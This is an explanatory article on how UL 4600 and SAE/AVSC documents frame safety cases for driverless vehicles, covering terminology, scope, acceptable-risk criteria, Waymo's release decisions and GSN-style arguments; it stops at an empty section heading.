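# UL 4600 and SAE Standards for Evaluating the Safety Case of Autonomous Vehicles

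## What UL 4600 and the SAE documents are for

UL 4600 is an American national standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It sets requirements for the developer's argument that such a vehicle is acceptably safe, but leaves the vehicle's design to the developer. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit American standards writer, published the first edition on 1 April 2020 under the title *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*. SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, publishes separate documents on automated driving that define terms, propose ways of measuring how a vehicle drives, and give guidance on testing and assessment. A developer preparing to put driverless cars on public roads will normally use both.

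### The vocabulary of automated driving

Most of the terms come from J3016, which SAE issued in January 2014. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the April 2021 revision. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE jointly publish a technically equivalent text. In *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an SAE International interview about the revision, one of the people responsible for J3016 compared it to a constitution because it stays general and other SAE task forces write more detailed definitions consistent with it.

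The joint text in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. In a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, the ADS consists of the sensors, computers and software that drive the car. The word "sustained" excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role.

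The dynamic driving task (DDT) is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. It excludes choosing a destination, so a robotaxi passenger who types in an address is not driving. J3016 uses the term DDT fallback for the response when the system fails or the car reaches the limits of what its ADS can handle. Either a person takes over, or the car must bring itself to a stable, stopped state, which J3016 calls a minimal risk condition.

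Those limits make up the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer designed the system to drive. For the robotaxi, the ODD might be the mapped streets of one district, below a set speed, with no snow on the ground. Every safety claim about the car depends on the ODD, because tests on dry streets provide very little evidence of how the car drives on ice.

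J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels according to who performs the driving task and who performs the fallback.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives | Who responds to a failure or the edge of the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The driver, while the system handles either steering or speed | The driver |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The driver, who supervises while the system handles both | The driver |
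| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The ADS | A person who must stay ready to take over |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | The ADS | The ADS |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The ADS, with no ODD limits | The ADS |

The robotaxi is at Level 4. A motorway feature that drives in heavy traffic but hands back to the person in the driver's seat when something goes wrong is at Level 3. Strictly, the level belongs to the feature in use rather than the car, since one car may offer several features at different levels. The level also depends on the role the designers assigned, regardless of what people actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. It does not measure quality, and two Level 4 cars can differ enormously in how well they drive.

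SAE and UL differ on some terms. J3016 lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated, while UL 4600 has "autonomous" in its title. The vocabulary is also due to change. ISO marks the text it shares with SAE as due for revision, and work on a successor began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards body.

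### The safety case and the missing driver

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It consists of claims, the reasoning that supports them, and evidence in the form of data or documents. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) gives a small example from a webinar. The example divides the aim of avoiding pedestrians into two actions: manoeuvring around pedestrians the vehicle has detected, and stopping if it cannot. Both actions require the vehicle to detect the pedestrian first, so a real safety case would also need a claim about detection, with its own evidence.

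UL 4600 took the idea of a safety case from British defence practice. Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's safety requirements for its contractors, defines a safety case in nearly the same words as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The British text requires the case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. The American announcement replaces "comprehensible" with "comprehensive" and so, intentionally or not, drops the useful requirement that a reader be able to follow the argument. In both settings, the organisation that built the system and knows it best bears the burden of proof.

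Car makers already had safety standards, but those standards were developed around a human driver. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers using it rate each hazard partly by its controllability, meaning how readily the driver or other people involved could avert the harm. If a steering aid cuts out, the driver can usually hold the lane, but in a robotaxi nobody can. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function falls short, as when a camera misreads a shadow. Semiconductor Engineering's *UL 4600*, written before the standard came out, attributed the problem to established safety measures that assume a driver or safety driver is present. The SAE paper *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) similarly judges both ISO standards insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and describes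 UL 4600 as one of the documents that help close the gap.

Drivers also do a lot of safety work that an analysis of component failures would not identify, such as noticing mud on the windscreen and waiting until a passenger is clear of the door. Without a driver, someone has to assign each of these jobs to the ADS, the operating company or the maintenance crew.

UL 4600 does not replace the older standards. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who contributed most to its technical content, calls it an umbrella framework in his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in September 2021. He expected most teams to keep using ISO 26262 or the American military standard MIL-STD-882 underneath it, though UL 4600 requires neither. ISO 26262 is being revised, and drafts of all twelve parts were open for comment until 7 November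 2026, according to *Standards Action* (2026), a weekly notice from the American National Standards Institute.

### How UL 4600 came about

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes hers as the first recorded traffic death involving an autonomous vehicle. On 26 April, Mike Wagner, chief executive of the safety company Edge Case Research, gave a talk on the state of autonomous-vehicle development at UL Ventures Day, an event held by Underwriters Laboratories. Afterwards Deborah Prince, a standards programme manager at Underwriters Laboratories, began talking with him about a standard. Koopman, then Edge Case Research's chief technology officer, led the technical drafting.

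UL 4600 is about vehicles that nobody supervises, and its first edition left out road testing. The Uber car that crashed in Tempe had a human operator at the wheel whose job was to supervise it, so the standard fits only loosely as a response to that crash. The timing fits, but none of the participants quoted in Mobility Engineering says that the crash prompted the standard.

A draft of UL 4600 existed by March 2019. It went to a standards technical panel, whose 31 members would vote on it. They came from Nissan, Intel, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the US Department of Transportation, universities, the Center for Auto Safety (a consumer group), and developers such as Argo AI, Aurora Innovation and Uber. Nat Beuse, head of safety at Uber's self-driving division, was among the first to join, and in July 2019 his division published its own safety case framework for others to use. The panel received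 hundreds of comments from outside stakeholders before voting to approve the text.

The first edition of UL 4600 was 281 pages long. ANSI's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) explains that this edition offered a general framework for autonomous systems but covered only light road vehicles in detail. Much of the length comes from lists of things a developer might forget, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that people mistake the document's length for the amount of work required, but developers need to address only the items that matter to their own vehicles.

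The second edition followed on 15 March 2022. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* lists revised requirements for the safety case, risk assessment, sensors and object tracking. According to ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), the panel also added a requirement that an occupant or authorised operator be able to leave the vehicle safely on demand, without conditions. The second edition also renamed the 2020 edition's "self-audit" a "self-assessment".

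The third edition of UL 4600, released in March 2023, added trucks. A separate panel had been working on a truck standard, UL 4600-2, until its members decided that automated trucks and cars did not differ enough to need two documents. UL then merged the panels and put truck examples into the main text. The third edition also added material on the aftermath of a crash, such as how to make a vehicle safe when it has stopped in a dangerous position, and what happens if parts of a damaged vehicle switch on by themselves. At the time of the June 2023 webinars, China was adopting UL 4600 as a national standard.

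No edition after the third had appeared in the public listings by the summer of 2026. In June 2026, ANSI's catalogue still labelled *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) "Most recent". The ANSI notice of 28 August lists proposed revisions to several other UL standards but none to UL 4600, though a proposal could have appeared in another week's notice. The pace of revision has clearly slowed. In 2020 UL expected to update the standard about once a year, but by December 2026 the third edition was more than three and a half years old. Koopman describes UL 4600 as being under continuous maintenance, meaning that the committee may revise it at any time. If such a standard goes four years without a revision, ANSI requires the publisher to reaffirm or withdraw it. UL 4600 reaches that limit in March 2027.

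### Who writes what

UL Standards & Engagement is the non-profit that writes UL 4600. It issued the first edition under its older name, Underwriters Laboratories. UL Solutions is a separate company, listed on the New York Stock Exchange, that sells testing and assessment. The *Frequently Asked Questions* add that UL Solutions had a vote on the UL 4600 panel, so a seller of assessments had some say in the text. A developer that wants an assessment can hire someone else.

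The voting body is now called a technical committee. According to UL Standards & Engagement, it has nearly 40 voting members, drawn from car makers, insurers, researchers, consumer organisations, government agencies and the supply chain. Anyone may propose a change, but only committee members vote.

Two SAE bodies write documents on automated driving. The On-Road Automated Driving committee writes formal SAE documents, including J3016. Experts on SAE committees take part as individuals and do not represent their employers. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), founded in 2019, is an industry programme of SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, and its members are companies. The AVSC says it aims to publish best practices quickly, in the hope that they will lead to industry-wide standards. Its documents cover Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles and are free to download. One describes how police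 and fire crews should expect to interact with a driverless car, and another covers the assessment of safety cases. The members agree on why a topic matters and what to recommend, and each developer decides how to carry out the recommendation.

An AVSC best practice therefore records what companies in the industry could agree on. UL 4600 needed the votes of a wider group, including a consumer advocate and a federal department. The AVSC's consensus is weaker evidence of outside approval, though its advice may still be right.

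Underwriters Laboratories and SAE International signed a memorandum of understanding in June 2020. According to I-Connect007's *Underwriters Laboratories, SAE International Sign Agreement to Collaborate on Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), they agreed to keep each other informed, avoid duplicating work where possible, help stakeholders take part in both organisations' projects and look for standards they could develop together. Jack Pokrzywa, SAE's director of ground vehicle standards, said they would apply aspects of UL 4600 in the documents of the On-Road Automated Driving committee. The published goals don't include a particular document or deadline.

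UL 4600 sets out what a safety case must address, in numbered clauses followed by lists of matters to consider. SAE and the AVSC supply the vocabulary, the measures and much of the practical guidance that a developer uses to complete the safety case. A robotaxi company would describe its service in J3016's terms, might measure its driving with AVSC metrics, and would then check its argument against UL 4600 for omissions.

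Koopman described the purpose of UL 4600 to Mobility Engineering as "standardizing the safety case," as opposed to the product. Neither UL 4600 nor any of the SAE documents is a driving test. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) announced on the day of publication that the first edition of UL 4600 contained no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. The standard doesn't set a number of test miles either. Instead, according to UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking*, the developer must argue that its combination of analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and road testing is strong enough for the vehicle at launch, and again for each software update.

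## Setting the scope and deciding what counts as safe enough

Before building the argument, a developer has to decide what the safety case covers and how much risk may remain once the engineering is done. A hypothetical robotaxi service illustrates these decisions. Its 200 driverless cars drive a total of 10 million miles a year, or 50,000 miles each. They operate day and night, but not in snow, on streets with speed limits up to 40 mph.

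### What belongs to the item

UL 4600 calls everything the safety case covers the "item". UL (2023) prefers this term to "system" or "product" in the third edition's scope text because a vehicle's safety may depend on infrastructure, services and support processes not normally considered part of a vehicle. For the robotaxi service, the item would include the cars, the cloud software that plans their routes, the maps, the remote-assistance centre and its phone link, and the depot where staff clean the sensors.

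A safety case can miss a hazard if its scope is too narrow. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions a mass stranding of robotaxis in San Francisco, reportedly caused by a concert elsewhere that overloaded the mobile phone network. A safety case for the car alone might show that each vehicle stops correctly when it loses its connection, but it would not cover a whole street of cars losing connection at the same time.

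### Conditions outside the ODD

UL 4600 does not require a car that can handle every condition. One of UL's examples is a farm field used as an overflow car park, with no lane markings and with cows and hay bales scattered about. A company can exclude such places from its ODD, but it must state the exclusion, because orderly roads are not the default under UL 4600. It must also argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk.

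UL illustrates this duty with unpaved roads that have no lane markings. The developer excludes them by mapping the area and confining the cars to mapped streets. But a paved street also loses its markings temporarily during resurfacing, often while still open to traffic. The developer therefore has to argue in the safety case that the company will learn about such streets quickly. The 40 mph limit in the invented service needs a similar argument, since a police diversion could send a car towards a 50 mph road.

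Snow is harder to exclude because it can arrive in the middle of a trip. In UL's example, the ODD excludes snow, but the safety case still covers snow that nobody forecast. The first argument is that the car can end its trip by stopping in its lane in the snow. The second, supported by evidence, is that such stops will be so rare in that location that the added risk is acceptable.

To quantify the second argument, suppose unforecast snow falls twice a year while the hypothetical service has 60 cars on the road. If every car stops in its lane, that makes 120 stops a year. If one such stop in 100,000 leads to a death, the expected number of deaths is 0.0012 a year, or 0.012 per 100 million miles. In a city where this happened twenty times a year, the rate would be 0.12 per 100 million miles.

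The one-in-100,000 figure would need its own evidence, because a stationary car can do harm without hitting anything. Koopman and Widen cite 74 San Francisco Fire Department reports of robotaxis interfering with its work. None of the incidents is known to have injured anyone, but blocking a fire engine delays its arrival.

Without a driver, the car also has to detect when it has left its ODD. Older safety cases could leave this job to a person, such as a pilot who is supposed to keep an aircraft out of extreme weather. Waymo (2020) says its cars reject trips that start, end or pass outside their mapped area, and that they detect conditions they were not designed for and bring themselves to a safe stop. It is simple to check that a car rejects such trips, but much less certain that it will detect unfamiliar conditions, since a system that has learned from examples may not recognise what the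 examples lacked. Koopman and Widen give the example of software that fails to identify a construction worker in yellow clothing as a person because too few people in its training data wore yellow.

### Where a human driver takes the scope out of UL 4600

The scope of UL 4600 ends where safety depends on a person driving well. In one of UL's two examples of handover, a car that should never hand control to an occupant tries to do so with three seconds' warning. The mistaken attempt is in scope, but whether three seconds is long enough and whether the occupant is a qualified driver are not.

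In the other example, the design allows a handover to a qualified driver who knows about it and gets ten seconds' warning. The scope includes a warning shorter than ten seconds and a fault that leaves the driver's brake pedal disabled. It again excludes whether ten seconds is enough, and it also excludes checking that the driver is alert and sitting in the right position.

UL splits remote driving in a similar way. The car's response to remote commands and the transmission of data to the remote driver are in scope, but the overall safety of remote driving is not. Waymo's 2020 account describes a more limited role for remote staff, who can confirm what a car has detected or tell it to pull over while the ADS does all the driving. If the invented company works this way, its safety case has to identify what the staff contribute to safety, though UL 4600 does not specify how to make sure they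 do their work well. If the company lets staff steer stranded cars remotely, it will need another standard, or an argument of its own, to show that this is safe.

Several other matters are outside the scope, including road testing of prototypes to the extent that safety depends on a human supervisor, the design of electric-vehicle batteries, the effectiveness of seat belts and airbags, and most cybersecurity details. The safety case should refer to these matters where relevant, but UL 4600 has no detailed lists for them.

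### Who defines acceptable risk

UL treats the acceptable level of risk as a legal, political and ethical question, and the definitions in UL 4600 leave the answer to the developer. As Koopman and Widen summarise them, an item is safe if the risk remaining after mitigation is acceptable as the safety case defines it, and "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in the safety case. Because the developer writes the safety case, two companies could conform to UL 4600 with very different targets.

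The invented company sets its target at 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, half the 1.2 it uses as the benchmark for human drivers. At the fleet's 10 million miles a year, the benchmark equals 0.12 deaths a year, or about one every eight years. The target equals 0.06, or about one every seventeen years, so the company would need a very long time to confirm from its own mileage that it meets the target.

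The benchmark is illustrative, and a real company would have to defend its choice. In a talk at MIT, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman (2023) put the American rate for 2019 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. State rates ranged from 0.51 in Massachusetts to 1.73 in South Carolina, and the rate was 0.86 on urban roads and 1.65 on rural ones. The urban figure suits a city robotaxi better, and half of it is 0.43. If the service operated in a place as safe as the Massachusetts average, a target of 0.6 would allow more deaths per mile than human drivers cause there.

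The comparison also depends on which cars people are driving. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine automated vehicles with a 10 per cent lower death rate, entirely because of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A person driving the same new car would do better than the computer in their example. They call this a risk subsidy, because the benefit of the braking system hides the harm that the computer driver adds. Comparing the automated vehicles with people driving modern cars would reveal that harm.

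There is also no agreement on how large the improvement should be. Koopman and Widen cite one study arguing that a 10 per cent improvement on human drivers justifies deployment, and another that found a four- to fivefold improvement might be tolerable and a hundredfold one broadly acceptable. When an MIT audience member asked, Koopman proposed a factor of 100, multiplying ten for uncertainty about performance by ten for the way automation redistributes risk. The invented company's factor of two is toward the low end of this range.

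### Four criteria and one difficult fleet

A lower total death rate can also hide an increase in deaths among one group. Suppose that, of the 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles under human driving, 0.2 are pedestrians and 1.0 are other people. That is close to the actual US proportion in 2022, when 7,522 of the roughly 40,000 people killed were pedestrians. Now suppose a robotaxi fleet meets the target of 0.6, but 0.4 of those deaths are pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths have doubled even though total deaths have halved. Koopman and Widen use this combination in *Redefining Safety* to show the limits of a single total.

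ISO 26262 defines safety as the **absence of unreasonable risk**, and ISO 21448 adopts the definition. Risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". United Nations and European Union rules on automated driving use the same idea with human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025). The fleet could in principle fail this criterion, since doubling pedestrian deaths may well be unacceptable under those moral concepts.

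Koopman and Widen write that, in practice, car makers tend to check that no individual hazard poses an unreasonable risk and then consider the vehicle safe. Whether a fleet passes then depends on why the pedestrians died. It fails if engineers can identify a defect, such as repeatedly failing to detect people in dark clothing, but may pass if the deaths have no common cause. In a more recent essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city full of robotaxis that all drive like an average 18-year-old. The roads become more dangerous, but there is no specific fault for a recall to fix. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, even equates absence of unreasonable risk with being "not dangerous enough to be recalled". This fairly describes how American recalls work, but it is narrower than the ISO definition.

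**Positive risk balance** means causing less harm than human drivers would. The German transport ministry's ethics commission made the idea prominent in 2017 by saying that licensing automated systems could be justified only if they promised at least some reduction in harm. The fleet easily meets this standard on total deaths. Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that a credible target should also cover injuries and consider whether vulnerable road users face more risk. A company using this broader target would compare pedestrian deaths separately and find the problem. The German commission was also separately concerned about vulnerable road users, but the car industry has mostly discussed the overall balance.

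**"As low as reasonably practicable"**, or ALARP, is the main British criterion. In Koopman's summary, it means reducing identified risks unless the cost is extreme. Doing better than human drivers is not enough. If slowing down near crossings would prevent half the pedestrian deaths and add a minute to each trip, the company has to slow the cars down. If nobody knows of an affordable remedy, ALARP gives pedestrians much less protection. Koopman and Widen think it may be both too strict and too lax for new technology, because it can require a company to reduce a risk that is already reasonable, yet allow an unacceptable risk to remain when no practicable measure would make it acceptable.

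**Koopman's multi-part definition** replaces the single test with several requirements that a vehicle must meet together. In *Breaking the Tyranny*, Koopman and Widen require a positive risk balance under comparable conditions, no transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups, and no negligent driving. They also call for conformance to industry safety standards, regulatory compliance, and attention to ethics and fairness. Koopman's later essay adds defensive driving and the effect on the whole transport system, since robotaxis could draw passengers away from safer buses and trains.

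The fleet fails this definition because it transfers risk to pedestrians, and no number of lives saved elsewhere offsets that. If it kills pedestrians by running red lights, it also fails on negligence. Koopman and Widen would hold a computer driver to the standard that already applies to human drivers, whose good record does not excuse a fatal crash caused by running a red light.

This strictness can lead to more deaths overall. Koopman and Widen quote a researcher, Goodall, who suggests that a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, even though it saves a net 900 lives. If the only alternative is human driving, keeping that vehicle off the road means 900 more deaths. Koopman proposes starting with a fleet that may save somewhat fewer people but meets the other conditions, then improving it. That works if engineers can fix the pedestrian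 problem without losing most of the benefit. If they can't, someone has to choose between fewer total deaths and a fairer distribution of them. Much of Koopman's case is a prediction that the public will reject a fleet like the one in Goodall's example. That prediction is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the public would be right to reject the fleet.

The rule against risk transfer also needs precise wording. If analysts divide road users into enough groups, at least one will probably look worse off by chance. Koopman's version forbids a "substantive" increase in risk to an identifiable group, so a developer should name the groups and the permitted margin before seeing the results. The invented company allows no more than 0.6 total deaths and 0.2 pedestrian deaths per 100 million miles. The pedestrian limit equals the human rate.

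### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, the robotaxi operator, has published more than most companies about how it makes this decision. It wrote in 2020 that new software, a major hardware change, the removal of the human test driver or a significant expansion of the ODD each requires a new decision on readiness. One guiding principle is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo predicts how often its cars would crash and compares the result with human benchmarks adjusted to the ODD. It gives most weight to the most severe events, including those that would injure vulnerable road users. It also measures whether the cars complete their trips and obey traffic rules.

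The successor to that paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), was written for Waymo. It sets out twelve criteria as a possible basis for the whole industry.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design shortfalls and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
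| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference model such as an unimpaired, attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and unduly slow driving |
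| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in real or simulated driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Known risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
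| Field safety | Problems in the operating fleet, which Waymo can suspend in whole or in part |

The paper includes no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators first need to agree on the measures. Waymo (2025) likewise says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready.

The decision involves three levels of staff. The specialist responsible for each method reports on the release and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves the targets and the release.

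Waymo does not treat any of the twelve criteria as dominant or as a formal gate that a release must pass before the others count. A single event has blocked a deployment in the past, but Waymo usually judges all twelve together. Under Koopman's definition, by contrast, failing one condition is enough for rejection. Waymo's separate review of vulnerable road users should reveal the doubling of pedestrian deaths in the difficult fleet, but an outsider cannot tell from the published criteria whether Waymo would then refuse the release.

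When the board approves a release, it also decides how Waymo introduces it. The board can exclude dense fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage or allow fewer miles in a city with heavier rain. A mileage cap reduces expected deaths without making the car safer per mile. If the invented service drove 5 million miles a year instead of 10 million, its target would allow 0.03 deaths a year instead of 0.06, but the rate would still be 0.6 per 100 million miles. The cap is most useful when the predicted rate is wrong, because fewer people are exposed to the error.

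### Thresholds taken from human driving

Engineers need more than a target for deaths to decide how much room a vehicle should leave when passing a cyclist. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Developing ADS Safety Performance Thresholds* (2023) is a 30-page guide to setting that kind of limit by studying how competent people drive. The developer chooses a scenario and a behaviour, filters and analyses data from naturalistic driving studies, which record people in ordinary traffic, and uses the results to set a target.

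Matthew Chee, principal engineer at the AVSC, explained the method to AutoVision News (2023) with the cyclist example. A manufacturer collects or buys records of cars passing cyclists and keeps those from city streets. It might find that drivers leave at least a certain gap, say 4 feet, in more than 60 per cent of good passes. It then decides whether to match that gap or drive more cautiously, for example by leaving 5 feet. A robotaxi that always left 4 feet would already give cyclists more room than the careful drivers in the remaining passes.

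Naturalistic studies record both good and bad driving, and the AVSC advises developers to use only the good. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as good before the data can supply a threshold. Jost reports in *SAE releases latest best practice for automated vehicle safety* that the comparison is meant to help describe a socially acceptable balance between safety, lawful driving, efficiency and comfort. The practice covers normal driving but not responses to equipment failures. It can help the invented company justify a passing distance, but the company would need separate evidence to connect that distance with a death rate.

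### Dividing the target among hazards

The target applies to the whole service, but engineers work on particular hazards. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) distinguishes microscopic risk, the risk in a single scene or scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk to society, such as the rate of fatal accidents. The invented company links the two with a budget that gives each group of hazards a share of the 0.6.

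| Source of harm | All deaths per 100 million miles | Pedestrian deaths included |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to avoid a pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Colliding with a vehicle or cyclist | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Hardware and software faults | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Stopping in a traffic lane | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Errors in mapping, maintenance or remote assistance | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Reserve for unidentified hazards | 0.08 | 0.03 |
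| **Total** | **0.60** | **0.18** |

The stops in unforecast snow use 0.012 of the 0.04 allowed for stopping in a traffic lane. In the city with twenty surprise snowfalls a year, they would use 0.12, three times the allowance. The company would have to find a safer way to stop, suspend service whenever snow was possible, or lower another row's allowance to cover the difference. The pedestrian column needs its own total because pedestrians can die in several ways. A team that looked only at the first row would miss almost half of the pedestrian deaths in the budget.

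A dangerous vehicle can pass if engineers check its hazards one at a time. Suppose they list 40 hazards and accept any that causes fewer than 0.04 deaths per 100 million miles. If each causes 0.035, all 40 pass, but together they cause 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the target and worse than the human benchmark. Splitting a hazard can also make it pass. A hazard that causes 0.06 deaths fails, but if the engineers list it as separate daytime and nighttime hazards that cause 0.03 each, both pass.

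According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 26262 does not explicitly require determining the net risk of the whole system. UL 4600 bases acceptability on the item as a whole and highly recommends, but does not require, adding up the risks.

The reserve covers situations too rare to have appeared in testing. Koopman and Wagner point out that events each rarer than once in 100 million miles may together happen more often than that. Fifty situations that each arise once in a billion miles would together arise once every 20 million miles, or once every two years for this fleet. If one in a hundred of those encounters caused a death, the situations would add 0.05 deaths per 100 million miles and use up most of the reserve.

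No company can yet fill in such a table completely from evidence. Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative total across such different sources of harm "is not currently achievable", and Waymo combines its criteria by judgement instead. A partial sum is still useful, because if the hazards that engineers can estimate already add up to more than 0.6, the service has missed its target regardless of the rest. Expected deaths can be added even when hazards are related, as long as each death is counted once. But a faulty software update could make several estimates wrong at once, by making the cars worse at avoiding pedestrians, more likely to hit other vehicles and more likely to stop in traffic.

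## Building the argument from claims and evidence

The robotaxi company has set a limit of 0.10 deaths per 100 million miles from its cars failing to avoid pedestrians. Its safety case has to give good reasons to believe that the cars will stay within that limit. Engineers build the case by dividing one broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each one directly with a test report or an analysis.

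### Claims, strategies and evidence

For the invented service, the top claim might be that the robotaxis are acceptably safe on the mapped streets of their district. No single test could establish this, so the company chooses a strategy for dividing the claim into sub-claims, such as writing one for each source of harm in the risk budget. One sub-claim might be that the robotaxis avoid pedestrians, including those who cross at night.

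Many developers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The reference text is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). Its six-step method for building a tree comes from Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis at the University of York. GSN calls a claim a "goal" and a reference to evidence a "solution". Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for drawing software, defines a strategy as a description of the inference between a goal and the goals that support it. Context specifies the meaning of terms or the operating conditions, a justification gives the reason for a choice, and an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

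In GSN's terms, the night-time branch might look like this:

| Label | Element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | At night, the car stops before reaching a pedestrian who is crossing its path |
| C1 | Context | Mapped streets, speeds up to 18 m/s (about 40 mph), dry or wet, no snow |
| S1 | Strategy | Compare detection distance with stopping distance, separately for dry and wet roads |
| G2 | Goal | On a dry road, the car detects the pedestrian from farther away than it needs to stop |
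| G3 | Goal | On a wet road, the car detects the pedestrian from farther away than it needs to stop |
| A1 | Assumption | The brakes take effect 0.5 s after detection |
| Sn1 | Solution | Night track tests in which the car detected pedestrians at 45 m |
| Sn2 | Solution | Brake tests showing 6 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one |

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises authors to make each goal a single, unambiguous statement. "The car handles pedestrians well at night" is ambiguous because two engineers could read the same test results and disagree about whether it is true.

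The main alternative to GSN is Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), a format that the British safety consultancy Adelard developed. Its claims and evidence correspond to GSN's goals and solutions, but its arguments differ from GSN's strategies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a CAE argument as a rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim they are examining. GSN lets an author connect a goal directly to sub-goals without a strategy between them, so it is easy to leave out the reason why the sub-goals are enough. In the night-time branch, that reason would be that a car which detects a pedestrian in time will also brake in time, an assumption that is plainly open to question once it is written out.

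Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, concluded that structured safety cases need more emphasis on reasoning and evidence. One of their examples is pointwise robustness, a mathematical check on whether small changes to one particular input alter a neural network's output. Passing the check on a thousand photographs shows that the network is robust to small changes in those photographs, but Bloomfield and colleagues found that it does not support a claim that the whole system is robust.

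Separating arguments about risk from arguments about confidence also makes a branch much easier to follow. This distinction recurs in the earlier work reviewed in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025). For example, an argument that the car stops in time is about risk, while an argument that the track staff measured the 45 m correctly, with calibrated equipment, is about confidence.

### What plain text gains and loses

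Waymo writes its safety case in tables of ordinary language rather than as a tree diagram. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, say that Waymo chose this format so that its staff could use the documents and keep them up to date. The format also leaves room for qualifications that would not fit in a box on a diagram.

Each row in Waymo's table has columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. Waymo added the last two in response to the engineer Nancy Leveson's criticism of GSN. She argued that its tree structure can encourage confirmation bias, because authors look for support for each box and stop when they find it. Favarò and colleagues accept that their tables may have the same weakness. For the night-time branch, the limitations column might list "no detection tests on wet roads", and the company would have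 to explain in the counter-argument column why it rejected a lower speed limit.

A safety case written as text lacks the visible links between claims and evidence that a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram provides. An unsupported claim is easy to spot in a GSN tree because nothing appears beneath it, but in a 300-page document it looks like any other sentence. GSN also uses a diamond to mark any claim that the author has knowingly left undeveloped. With explicit links, software can trace a changed test report to every claim that depends on it, which is much harder with paragraphs.

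Outsiders usually need the argument explained in prose. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023), a conference paper from the self-driving truck company Aurora, recommends a report that explains the argument without making readers go through hundreds or thousands of pieces of evidence. Such a report is a good introduction, but readers cannot check its claims without seeing the evidence.

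### A pedestrian crossing at night

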